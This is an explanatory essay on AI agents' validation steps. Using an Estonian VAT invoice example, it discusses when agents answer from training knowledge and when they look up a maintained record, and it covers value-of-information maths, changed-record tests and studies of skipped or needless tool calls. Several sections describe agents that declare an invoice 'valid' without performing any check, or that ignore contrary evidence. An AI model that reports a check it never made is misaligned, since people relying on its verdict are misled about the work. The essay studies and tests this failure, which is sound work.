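# Live Records Versus Training Knowledge in the Validation Steps of AI Agents

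## What a validation step asks and where the answer can come from

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as processing a supplier's invoices or changing a customer's booking. Most such tasks contain at least one validation step, where the agent must confirm that something is correct or permitted before continuing. For example, it may need to check whether the tax rate on an invoice is right or whether a fare allows cancellation. The agent can answer from what the language model learned in training, or it can consult a source that somebody keeps up to date. The two answers usually agree, so the difference between them is easy to overlook until a fact changes.

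### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a very large body of text adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, which then stay fixed while people use it. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from those weights without looking anything up, such as that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia.

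A model's training cutoff is the date after which events are absent, or nearly absent, from its training data. Developers commonly publish this date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and the company warns that its models may lack accurate information about anything later. Even a new model can be out of date at release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, about two months earlier. Anthropic will not retire it before September 2027, by which time its training data will be more than a year old.

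A model on its own only produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, from the AI company Hugging Face, defines an agent as "a model plus everything around it that lets it act". The part that matters most here is the harness, the ordinary software that passes messages to the model, runs the actions it requests and decides when to stop. The model requests an action through a tool call, in which it writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs in a fixed structure. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Because the harness runs the requests, it can also refuse them, and Modular's company documentation, *Agent harnesses*, describes it as executing "approved actions".

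The model therefore never accesses a database itself. If it writes no tool call, the harness reads nothing, but the model can still output exactly the sentence ("the rate is valid") it would have given after a real check.

### The record that settles the question

A reference record is the maintained external source, such as a registry or an official rate table, that settles a validation question. A lookup means reading that record during the task.

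People who check identities have used similar terms for years. The US standards agency NIST, in the *Glossary* to its digital identity guidelines, defines validation as confirming that the evidence and attributes a person supplies are authentic, accurate and tied to a real-life identity. NIST also distinguishes the issuing source, which generates the data, from the authoritative source, which has access to the issuer's information or holds verified copies of it. An issuing source can also be an authoritative source. Agencies often decide by policy which sources count as authoritative before any validation begins. NIST had documents such as passports and licences in mind, but the same practice suits an agent checking a tax rate. The people responsible for the task should choose the reference record beforehand rather than let the agent rely on whatever source it comes across.

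### Well formed, once correct, correct now

Programmers already use the word "validation" for something narrower. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, divides the practice into syntactic checks, which test whether an input has the right format, and semantic checks, which test whether its content falls within expected bounds, such as a range or a list of allowed values. Either way, the program compares the input with rules that somebody wrote earlier. For an agent's validation steps it helps to cut the matter differently and ask three questions of the same input:

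- Is it well formed?
- Was it ever correct?
- Is it correct now?

Electronic invoices show how far apart these can lie. Peppol, a set of specifications that businesses and public bodies use to exchange such invoices, includes rules that a computer can apply automatically. One of them requires a line in the standard value-added tax (VAT) category to carry a rate above zero. Another requires the tax to equal the taxable amount multiplied by the rate. An invoice for €1,000 at 22%, with €220 of tax, satisfies both rules. The same invoice at 23%, with €230 of tax, also satisfies both, although 23% has never been Estonia's standard rate. For goods that an Estonian company supplies in August 2025, the answers come out like this:

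| Standard rate on the invoice | Well formed? | Ever correct in Estonia? | Correct for August 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | No | No |
| 23% | Yes | No | No |
| 22% | Yes | Yes, from January 2024 to June 2025 | No |
| 24% | Yes | Yes, from July 2025 | Yes |

A program can fill in the "well formed" column from the invoice and the general rules alone. "22%" and "24%" have the same format, so checking the format more carefully won't distinguish them. The other two columns depend on what Estonian law was at particular times.

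Peppol's rules for Oman include an apparent exception, *ALIGNED-IBRP-S-05-OM*, which requires the rate on a standard-rated line to be exactly 5. A program that applies this rule rejects a wrong rate without consulting anything outside itself. It compares each invoice with a stored value called "standardVatRate", which somebody copied into the rule from the reference record, not from the pattern of the invoice. If Oman changes its tax, this copy will be out of date until somebody updates it.

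VAT numbers raise the same difficulty. A number can have the right country prefix and the right number of digits and still not belong to any registered business. The European Union's *Check a VAT number (VIES)* describes a tool that queries the national VAT databases at the time of the search and returns "valid" or "invalid". An "invalid" result can mean that the number does not exist or that its owner has not activated it for trade within the EU. The national databases also do not always reflect changes immediately. VIES checks whether a number is registered for cross-border trade, which may not be what the agent needed to know.

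### An Estonian invoice from August 2025

The word "now" in the third question must refer to a specific date. For a cancellation, this is normally the moment of cancelling, and for VAT it is the time of supply, which can be well before an agent examines the invoice.

Estonia raised its standard rate twice in eighteen months. The Estonian Tax and Customs Board, in *Value added tax*, gives the dates: from 20% to 22% on 1 January 2024, and from 22% to 24% on 1 July 2025. The law itself agrees. Section 15 of the *Value-Added Tax Act* (2003), in Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, sets the rate at 24% with effect from 1 July 2025. Arranged by date, the record looks like this:

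| Time of supply | Standard VAT rate in Estonia |
|---|---|
| Up to 31 December 2023 | 20% |
| 1 January 2024 to 30 June 2025 | 22% |
| From 1 July 2025 | 24% |

Under section 11 of the Act, the time of supply is generally the date of dispatch or the date of payment, whichever comes first. In an example from the Estonian Tax and Customs Board, a buyer who paid the full price in June 2025 for goods that arrived in July pays 22%. In another, the buyer paid part of the price in June and the rest on delivery in August, so the advance is taxed at 22% and the remainder at 24%. In a third, a company sold goods in May and the customer returns them in July, and the credit invoice carries the original 22%. A 22% rate on a document dated after 1 July is therefore not necessarily an error, and the agent needs the dates of payment and delivery as well as the percentage.

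To keep such complications out, suppose that an Estonian company sells ordinary standard-rated goods for €1,000 before tax. It dispatches them on 14 August 2025, the buyer pays in full on the same day, and there was no advance payment. The invoice shows VAT at 22%, or €220. The correct figures are 24% and €240. (The rates and dates are real. The company, the invoice and the lookup tool in what follows are imaginary.)

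The buyer's accounts department uses an agent to check incoming invoices, and the model inside it has a training cutoff in mid-2024. This assumed cutoff matters because the Estonian parliament passed the amending law on 11 December 2024, more than six months before the new rate took effect, so a model with a cutoff in early 2025 might reproduce the coming rate from news reports. A model as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 has about a year of training text from after the change, so an equivalent example for it would need a rate that changed after June 2026.

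In one run, the agent answers from parametric knowledge. The harness sends the model the text of the invoice with an instruction to confirm the VAT rate. Without making a tool call, the model replies that Estonia's standard rate is 22%, that 22% of €1,000 is €220, and that the invoice is valid. The harness treats the reply as final and releases the invoice for payment. The arithmetic is right, and the rate was correct when the training data ended, but the rate has since risen, so the invoice is €20 short.

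In the other run, the same model with the same weights writes a tool call for the Estonian standard rate, with 14 August 2025 as the time of supply. The harness reads the rate table and returns 24%, in force since 1 July 2025. The model now has both the invoice's 22% and the table's 24% in its input. It flags the mismatch, and the harness holds the invoice back for correction. The only addition is one line of text from the rate table, and without it the model would still produce 22%.

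An agent can easily leave the date out of that request. The board's short list of rates, *VAT rates and supply exempt from tax*, last updated on 5 November 2025, gives 24%, 13%, 9% and 0% but no earlier rates. An agent that compared our August invoice with this list would reach the right verdict. But it would wrongly reject a 22% rate on an invoice for goods delivered and paid for in May 2025, because it would have checked an official source for the wrong date.

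### Stale answers, invented answers and search results

The 22% in the memory-only run is a stale answer, meaning that it was once true but no longer is. An answer of 23% would have been invented, because that rate was never true at any date. Both are wrong for August 2025, and an agent that acts on either will pass a bad invoice. A stale rate is harder to catch because many genuine documents support it, while an invented rate has little support anywhere, so a second opinion will usually expose it.

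An answer can also be out of date when its rate is correct, as with "24%, until the end of 2028". The Baltic Times' *Higher VAT, excise duties take effect from Tuesday* (2025) reports that the 24% rate was originally due to lapse at the end of 2028, but that the government then decided to make it permanent.

Lookups should be kept separate from general document retrieval because old documents remain in circulation. Many AI systems search the web or a collection of files, select the passages that best match a question, and add them to the model's input. This often brings in facts from after the training cutoff, but a good match for "Estonia standard VAT rate" may be an outdated page. *Other taxes*, from the accounting firm PwC, gives the standard rate as 22%, which was correct when the page was last reviewed on 29 May 2025 but wrong about a month later. It also gives 14% for hotel accommodation,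 although the Act has had 13% since January 2025, so not every error on a reputable page is due to age. Grant Thornton's *Indirect tax Estonia* also gives 22% as the current rate, though it lists the rise to 24% as a coming change, with the abandoned 2028 end date. SalesTaxHandbook's *EE Value-added tax (VAT) Rates Estonia* gives 20% under a heading for 2026, more than two years after that rate ended.

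Even official web pages can be out of date. An older handbook text from the Estonian Tax and Customs Board still gives 22% as the standard rate, beneath a notice that the instructions are being updated. An agent that retrieved this text along with the PwC and Grant Thornton pages would have three reputable sources listing 22%, and might well treat their agreement as confirmation, even though that rate is wrong for an August supply.

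In a lookup, the agent requests one value from a source designated in advance, specifying conditions such as country and date. A lookup can use the same technical means as retrieval. Fetching a web page counts as a lookup if the page is the reference record and the agent reads the part that applies. Riigi Teataja suits this well because the gazette marks each consolidated version of the Act with the period it is in force, and the 24% clause with the date it took effect. PwC's page shows only when somebody last reviewed it.

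## Why a correct answer from training is not a check

Suppose the same agent receives an invoice for goods that the buyer received and paid for in May 2025, again with VAT at 22%. This time the run without a lookup ends in the right verdict, because 22% was the rate in May. But the model has done nothing different. It produced 22% from its weights, as it did for the August invoice, and it would have done so whatever the rate table contained. The case against counting this as a check has two premises and a conclusion:

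1. A check of a record must be able to come out differently if the record differs.
2. An answer from parametric knowledge depends on the training data and the prompt, and not on what the record contains now.
3. So an answer from parametric knowledge does not check the record, even when it is right.

### The two premises

The first premise is about what "checking" means. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a person who tries to confirm a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* says the passage's two main points are that justification means appealing to something independent, and that consulting the mental timetable is like buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. Asking a model a second time whether Estonia's rate is 22% has the same problem, because the second answer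 comes from the same weights as the first.

The second premise follows from how agents work. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that when an agent analyses data, the data can reach its answer only through the results of tool calls. The record did once affect the weights indirectly, because the law set the rate at 22% and people wrote that figure in the training text, but changes made after the training data ends cannot affect them. The premise does not apply if the harness pastes today's rate into the prompt, because the harness has then done the lookup.

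In *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models answer correctly without the information needed to determine the answer. They cut device logs short so that the visible part was consistent with two complete logs that gave different answers. Qwen3-32B still matched the hidden answer in 87 of 203 cases and appropriately declined to answer in only seven. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 85 and declined 21.

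Agents with full access to the evidence can also give correct answers without looking at much of it. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested seven commercial models on finding the cause of database faults. The models named the right cause 48% of the time on average, but in about 18% of those correct cases they had inspected less than half of the evidence that the reference path required. In the paper's worked example, an exchange-rate table serves the previous day's rates, which makes a revenue figure $3 million too low. One agent inspects the rates and the payments, while another reads only the revenue figure and a log, then guesses. Both name the exchange-rate table, so a score for the final answer would not distinguish them. Such guesses need not come from training, since the description of a fault can reveal its cause, and some agents may have taken a valid route that the grader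 did not recognise.

### Reliable memory, fixed facts and faulty records

An answer from training is unchecked even if such answers are right 99 times in 100. Accepting it may well be reasonable, depending on how serious an error would be. But average reliability can be misleading in a validation step, which exists to catch exceptions. If 97 of 100 invoices carry the right rate, a program that approves everything is right 97% of the time and catches no errors. A model could likewise give the right answer for nearly every tax rate and fail on the few that changed recently, which are probably also the ones that suppliers get wrong.

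Some facts never change. Estonia's rate for May 2025 is now in the past, and a person's blood type normally stays the same for life. The second premise still holds for such facts, because if the model learned the wrong value and answers from training, nothing in the record will correct it. But the value will not go out of date, which removes one reason for a lookup. Most facts that seem fixed do change, though slowly, and could change tomorrow. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Tim Cook's association with Apple, a slow-changing fact that a person can recall, with Apple's newest chip, which a person should look up.

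Records also contain errors. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists outdated and incorrect tool data among the reasons why tool outputs and model knowledge conflict. How much this matters depends on the record. The published Act sets Estonia's VAT rate, so a model that gives a different rate is wrong. A warehouse database only describes what is on the shelves, and the description may be wrong. Checking the database shows what it contains, but somebody has to count the boxes to confirm what is in stock. The model's memory is a poor substitute for counting, since at best it holds an older copy of the same kind of record.

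The remaining objection is that lookups take time and money, and many are unnecessary. Qian and colleagues found that older models called tools unnecessarily more than 30% of the time, though much of their evidence came from school arithmetic problems, where no fact can go out of date. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested web search on 500 requests to describe people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Of the 150 answers that the smaller GPT-OSS-120B got right or nearly right without search, 48 became less accurate with it. Looking something up in a designated record is different from searching the web, so these figures probably overstate the harm it would do. They still show that the case for always looking things up must take these drawbacks into account.

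### When a lookup is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the answer from memory is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a lookup. Without a lookup, the expected loss is p × L. With a lookup that always returns the right value, the agent pays c and loses nothing else. It should therefore look up when

p × L > c.

If the answer still has a probability q of being wrong after the lookup, the lookup saves less and the condition becomes (p − q) × L > c.

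Economists and decision theorists call this reasoning the value of information. *ToolGate* (2026) applies it to tool calls and credits the idea to Howard in 1966, and Wu and colleagues use the same rule. In the version in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 point if the model answers directly and γ points, somewhat less than 1, if it retrieves first. The model should retrieve when γ times its chance of being right after retrieval is at least its chance of being right without it. If retrieval always gives the right answer, this reduces to p ≥ 1 − γ, so 1 − γ corresponds to c/L.

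To use the rule, one needs an estimate of p. Suppose that a fact changes at a constant average rate of λ times a year and that the model's knowledge is τ years old. Divide τ into n short intervals, each with a probability of about λτ/n of containing a change. The probability of no change in any of them is (1 − λτ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λτ) as the intervals get shorter. The probability that the fact has changed at least once is therefore

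p = 1 − e^(−λτ).

Take a fact that changes once in five years on average, so that λ = 0.2, and knowledge that is eighteen months old, so that τ = 1.5. Then λτ = 0.3 and p = 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 0.26. If an error costs €400 in staff time and corrected filings, the expected loss from relying on memory is about €104 for each validation. The result depends heavily on how often the fact changes:

| Average time between changes | λ per year | Probability of a change in 1.5 years | Expected loss at €400 per error |
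|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| 50 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | €12 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 0.26 | €104 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.95 | €380 |

Lookups are usually far cheaper than this. Wu and colleagues spent at most $5.80 when they let GPT-5.5 decide when to search, and it searched on about 160 of the 500 requests, at less than four cents each. If a lookup costs four euro cents, then for the five-year fact it pays for itself once the model's knowledge is a little over four hours old, and every training cutoff is older than that. If an error costs only ten cents, the expected loss is 2.6 cents, which is less than the price of the lookup, so the agent should answer from memory. A €30 phone call to a registry is worth making if an error costs €400, but not if it costs €100.

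The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The model knew the correct value to begin with. If the probability of that was only 0.9, the probability of a wrong answer rises to 1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.3), or 0.33, and the expected loss to €133.
- The knowledge was current at the start of the period τ. Training text can be much older than the cutoff, which makes the real τ longer.
- Changes come at a constant rate. Tax rates change on announced dates, and Estonia's changed twice in eighteen months, so an estimate of λ depends a good deal on which years one counts.
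- A changed fact does not change back. A temporary tax cut that has expired leaves the old answer correct again, and the formula then overstates the risk.

A different model is better suited to quantities that drift gradually instead of jumping. *Chronofy* (2026) models such a quantity as wandering around an average, and derives that a measurement's usefulness decays exponentially with age, at a rate that depends on the type of fact and is zero for blood type.

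The agent's developers can estimate λ and L for each type of validation in advance. They should not leave the decision to the model, because Wu and colleagues found that models often misjudge when they need a tool.

### Changing the record to see whether the verdict changes

The first premise also suggests a test, in which a developer runs the validation step in a test environment with a copy of the record, changes the copy, and runs the step again with the same input. If the step checks the record, its verdict should change.

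For the VAT example, a tester can give the agent an invoice at 24% for goods supplied in August 2025, which is valid under the original rate table, and then change the table's rate for that date to 26%, which makes the same invoice invalid. A model that relies on a memorized rate will give the same verdict both times, approving the invoice if it memorized 24% and rejecting it if it memorized 22%, so one of its verdicts will be wrong. The edit has to change the correct verdict. An invoice at 22% would not work, because it is invalid under both versions of the table.

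Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The tester should repeat the run with the table unchanged, since a model can give different answers to the same input, and should also edit something irrelevant, such as Latvia's rate, which should not change the verdict. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this principle by pairing versions of a task that differ in exactly one respect, so that the agent should act in one and decline in the other. An agent that always acts scores 100% on the versions that call for action and 0% on the others.

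Reading one run carefully cannot replace the second run. Zhang and Li prove this by showing that any run, however thorough it looks, could have come from an agent that would change its answer if the data changed or from one that would not. An evaluator who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score.

Zhang and Li also ran the most thorough published test of this kind. They took 18 questions about gene activity in cells and prepared versions of the data files with the evidence for the answer intact, missing or reversed. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data pointed to a different answer, only 61% of runs gave that answer. Only 41% of runs were correct on the original data and also responded properly to both the missing and the reversed evidence. In one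 run, the agent noted that a gene was absent from the dataset but still gave it as the answer.

Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about particular genes, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the models could evidently analyse the data. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. An agent checking a tax rate has less reason to distrust contradictory data, since official rates do change.

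A second test is closer to a booking or a refund. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) edited one field in airline and retail customer records so that company policy required a different tool call. They mostly tested fast models that choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning. Four of the stronger ones (JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B) answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed the call in only 22% to 57% of cases. Eikos-27B did best, at 72%, and never changed its call after an irrelevant edit. Li and colleagues tested single decisions on recorded conversations, so the results do not show how complete agents would perform.

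Passing the changed-record test shows that the verdict depended on the record in those runs. Twenty passes in twenty independent runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Passing also does not show that the agent would notice a faulty record, because a model that repeats whatever the tool returns will pass every time. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) gave small models false tool results on questions they had answered correctly without help. The four instruction-tuned models, with seven to nine billion weights each, kept the correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases.

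The agent may fail because it made no lookup, read a stored copy that the tester forgot to edit, or found the same information elsewhere. Kwok and colleagues had similar trouble explaining unchanged answers in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which they hid pieces of evidence at the moment the agent opened them. Only two of 17 correct and well-supported diagnoses changed, and they could not determine whether the agent had ignored the evidence in the other 15 or found enough in what remained. The harness's log of tool calls helps narrow down the cause. If it shows that the agent read the edited row but gave the same verdict, adding a lookup will not fix the step, because the agent already makes one.

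## Why models skip the lookup when an input looks familiar

If the log contains no tool call, the model answered without a lookup. A harness can force a call, but when the call is optional, whether the model makes it depends on the same word-by-word process that produces the rest of its text.

### How a model comes to call a tool or answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model picks one. In many models a tool call opens with a special token, so whether the model looks anything up depends on how that token compares with the tokens that would begin an ordinary answer. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, express the comparison as

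P(call) = p(tool) / (p(tool) + p(other)),

where p(tool) is the probability of the token that opens a tool call and p(other) is the probability of the likeliest alternative. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the model makes the call when P(call) is above 0.5.

In the August invoice example, with invented probabilities, the model might give 0.15 to opening a tool call and 0.60 to "The", the first word of "The rate is valid". P(call) is then 0.15/0.75, or 0.2, and the agent makes no lookup. The comparison doesn't test whether the model's 22% rate is still current.

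A familiar input plausibly makes a model more likely to answer without doing the lookup. "Estonia", "VAT" and "22%" appeared together in many training documents, so a sentence confirming the rate is a likely continuation. A small supplier's registration number appeared in few documents or none, so no particular answer is especially likely. The instructions, the tool description and the model's training also affect these probabilities, and they can outweigh familiarity.

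Models may be more likely to look something up if they write out their reasoning before deciding whether to do so. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which one model coordinates several others. When the coordinating model didn't write out its reasoning, it often stopped at a plausible guess from memory without verifying it, but when it did, it planned a series of searches and checked the answer.

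### Features that respond to known names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside models for something that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token of the text it processes. The researchers analysed these activations with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break each list down into a few components. Many of these components, called features, correspond to something a person can name.

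Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for internal features that were active for only one of the two groups. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers artificially raised the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

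Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit makes the model respond that it has too little information to answer. A question about a well-known person activates a "known entities" feature, which suppresses this default, and the model answers. The same suppression can occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer. Anthropic cautioned that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

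Later tests in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) weaken the explanation these findings suggest for skipped lookups, that a familiar name suppresses whatever would otherwise have made the model hold back. The tests confirmed that the two Gemma features separate known from unknown names and that the original manipulation works, raising the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33% to 79%. But the manipulation pushed the unknown-entity feature far beyond any value seen on ordinary text. At a high but natural value, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Copying the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in how often the model declines the two, and even that could have been chance.

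Familiarity may still matter in some broader form. When Che and Li copied an overall signal of the difference between known and unknown names, it reproduced 89% of the usual difference in Llama 3.1 8B but only 27% in Gemma. Removing the same signal from Llama barely changed its behaviour, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. A model can also have a signal of unfamiliarity without becoming cautious. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separates fictional from real entities, yet pushes the output away from words such as "fictional" and towards "The", the start of a made-up answer.

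The link between these findings and skipped lookups is an inference, because the experiments examined whether a model answers or declines, not whether it calls a tool. The features respond to names, but an invoice check depends on one fact about the named entity, and that fact may have changed while the name stayed familiar. The models are also small or long superseded. A direct test would give a current model a lookup tool, ask it the same question about well-known and obscure entities, and count the tool calls.

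### Seven models deciding when to search

Researchers can measure how often models skip a tool that would have helped, even without knowing why they skip it. Wu and colleagues ran seven models in three setups, one with no tool, one where the model had to use the tool every time, and one, called self-decision, where the model chose whether to use it. Comparing the first two setups shows whether the tool would have helped with a given request, and the third shows whether the model used it.

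Let s_NT be the model's score on a request without the tool and s_AT its score when it must use the tool, both between 0 and 1. The framework then has four quantities:

- **True need:** s_NT falls below an acceptable level, which is 0.9 for the main task.
- **Perceived need:** the model reports that it needs help, or that it does not know the answer, when asked without a description of the tool.
- **True utility:** s_AT − s_NT, which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse.
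- **Perceived utility:** the model calls the tool in the self-decision setup.

No score can exceed 1, so utility is at most 1 − s_NT. If the answer is already perfect, a search can only leave the score unchanged or lower it.

Three of the six tasks offered web search: describing 500 entities taken from real chats, answering 500 real user queries, and answering 314 short factual questions. The other three offered a calculator, for word problems with large numbers, chains of multiplications, and squares of numbers up to 40 digits long. For the entity task, GPT-4o split each description into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share of claims that were correct. The results on that task were as follows, with the percentage of requests on which the model searched in brackets:

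| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
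| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The last column uses the better of the two scores for each request, chosen after both are known, so a real agent could not count on matching it. It also includes lucky runs, particularly for GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues ran with random sampling.

Mistral is the clearest case of skipped searches, because it never searched in the entity task and scored 0.70, when searching every time would have given it 0.83. It could call the tool, and did so for 44% of the real user queries and 80% of the short factual questions. The wording may explain part of the difference. Every request in the entity task used the phrase "tell me what you know about", which encourages an answer from memory, while the short questions were about specific facts. An appendix table in the paper gives the same scores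 but different call counts for several models, including 172 searches for Mistral, so the call rates are less certain than the scores.

GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of requests, close to the best rate of 39%, but it gained nothing over never searching because it searched on the wrong requests. GPT-OSS-120B chose better, and got nearly three quarters of the benefit of constant searching with 30% of the searches. When Wu and colleagues repeated the task with Perplexity's search engine, GPT-OSS-120B still skipped the search on 94 of the 173 requests where it would have helped, and 65 of the 144 searches it did make did not help.

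A model's report of whether it needed help did not reliably predict whether it searched. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had reported needing help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting no need, and Llama's reports had little connection to whether it searched. Rewording the question about needing help also changed the models' answers.

### Needless and harmful calls

Models make the opposite mistake just as readily. Cheng and colleagues counted both errors in four small models that had access to a search tool, using the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. They ran each question ten times without the tool and treated a search as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong.

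| Model | Search necessary, but skipped | Search unnecessary, but made |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 146 of 215 | 108 of 602 |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 of 256 | 189 of 561 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 130 of 228 | 122 of 589 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 164 of 222 | 104 of 595 |

All four models skipped more than half of the necessary searches while making many unnecessary ones. The balance depends on the task as well as the model. On 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unnecessary calls and skipped only 140 necessary ones, while Llama 3.2 3B skipped 1,559 of 2,085 necessary ones. A general tendency to call tools too often or too rarely cannot explain these results.

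Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that models overuse tools by default. Their benchmark, When2Tool, includes 2,250 single-step tasks that test calculation, factual knowledge and the ability to follow a procedure, each at three levels of difficulty. With no instruction about when to use tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone, though a model could solve most of those tasks unaided.

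Stronger models show the same pattern in mathematics. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, sorted school-level problems by whether a model solved them at least half the time without tools. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 tool calls on the problems they could solve and 0.58 on those they could not, so difficulty hardly affected how often they used tools. Access to tools raised their average accuracy on the hard problems from 16% to 46%, but lowered it on the easy ones from 93% to 86%. Sorting by unaided score probably exaggerates both changes, because luck in the unaided runs can put a problem in the wrong group.

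Zeng and colleagues found that models did not make fewer tool calls as their unaided success improved. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without help, yet both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems that they almost never solved. This counts against any simple rule that models skip tools whenever the material is familiar. However, these were mathematics problems, where a tool helps with calculation, so the finding may not extend to looking up facts.

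Training accounts for some of the overuse. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, an extra call carries no penalty, and Zeng and colleagues saw calls increase by 65% during such training. When they also rewarded making fewer calls, calls fell by 67% in a model with seven billion weights and 61% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy. The same change could harm an agent that validates invoices, because it would teach the model to skip the calls that serve as checks.

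Some needless calls also make answers worse. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour without searching, and every claim was correct. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote about the club instead, with only 58% of its claims correct. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes a case where a search returned the wrong identifier and the model used it instead of the correct one it had recalled from memory. It also describes cases where a search returned nothing and the model gave up on a question it could have answered.

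Wu and colleagues found such losses across whole tasks. On the short factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without search and 0.57 when it had to search. In hindsight, searching was the best choice on only 11% of the questions. Even a reliable tool can lower scores. Mistral's score on the word problems fell from 0.52 to 0.28 when it had to use a calculator. The calculator always computes correctly, but the model still has to enter the right expression and use the result.

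### Why a correct answer counts as "no need"

All these studies judge whether a model needed a tool by how well it does without one. Wu and colleagues count a tool as needed when the model's unaided score is low, Cheng and colleagues when the model gives at least one wrong answer in ten, and Sun and colleagues when it fails the task without a tool. This approach makes sense if the aim is to get correct answers using as few resources as possible.

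A validation step instead aims to find out what the record contains, which a correct guess does not do. By the studies' definition, an agent that approved the May 2025 invoice from memory did not need a lookup, while one that approved the August invoice did. The model answered 22% both times, so its answer does not indicate whether a lookup was needed. Whether a lookup counts as needed also depends on the age of the answer key. If the key dates from before July 2025, an outdated 22% counts as correct, and the study records no need for the search that would have exposed the error.

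The counts of needless calls therefore overstate the waste in a validation step, and the counts of skipped calls understate how many checks are missed. GPT-5.5's best policy on the entity task would search on 39% of requests, which would leave 61% unchecked if the requests were validations. The evidence that search results can mislead a model still applies to validation, at least for agents that search the open web.

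### Reading need from a model's activations

The simplest way to change how often a model calls tools is to change its instructions. Sun and colleagues compared several prompts with a classifier, a small program that reads the model's activations and predicts whether it needs the tool. The classifier takes h, the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and computes

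σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on 900 tasks adjusts w and b until the output is close to 1 for tasks that the model failed without tools and close to 0 for the rest.

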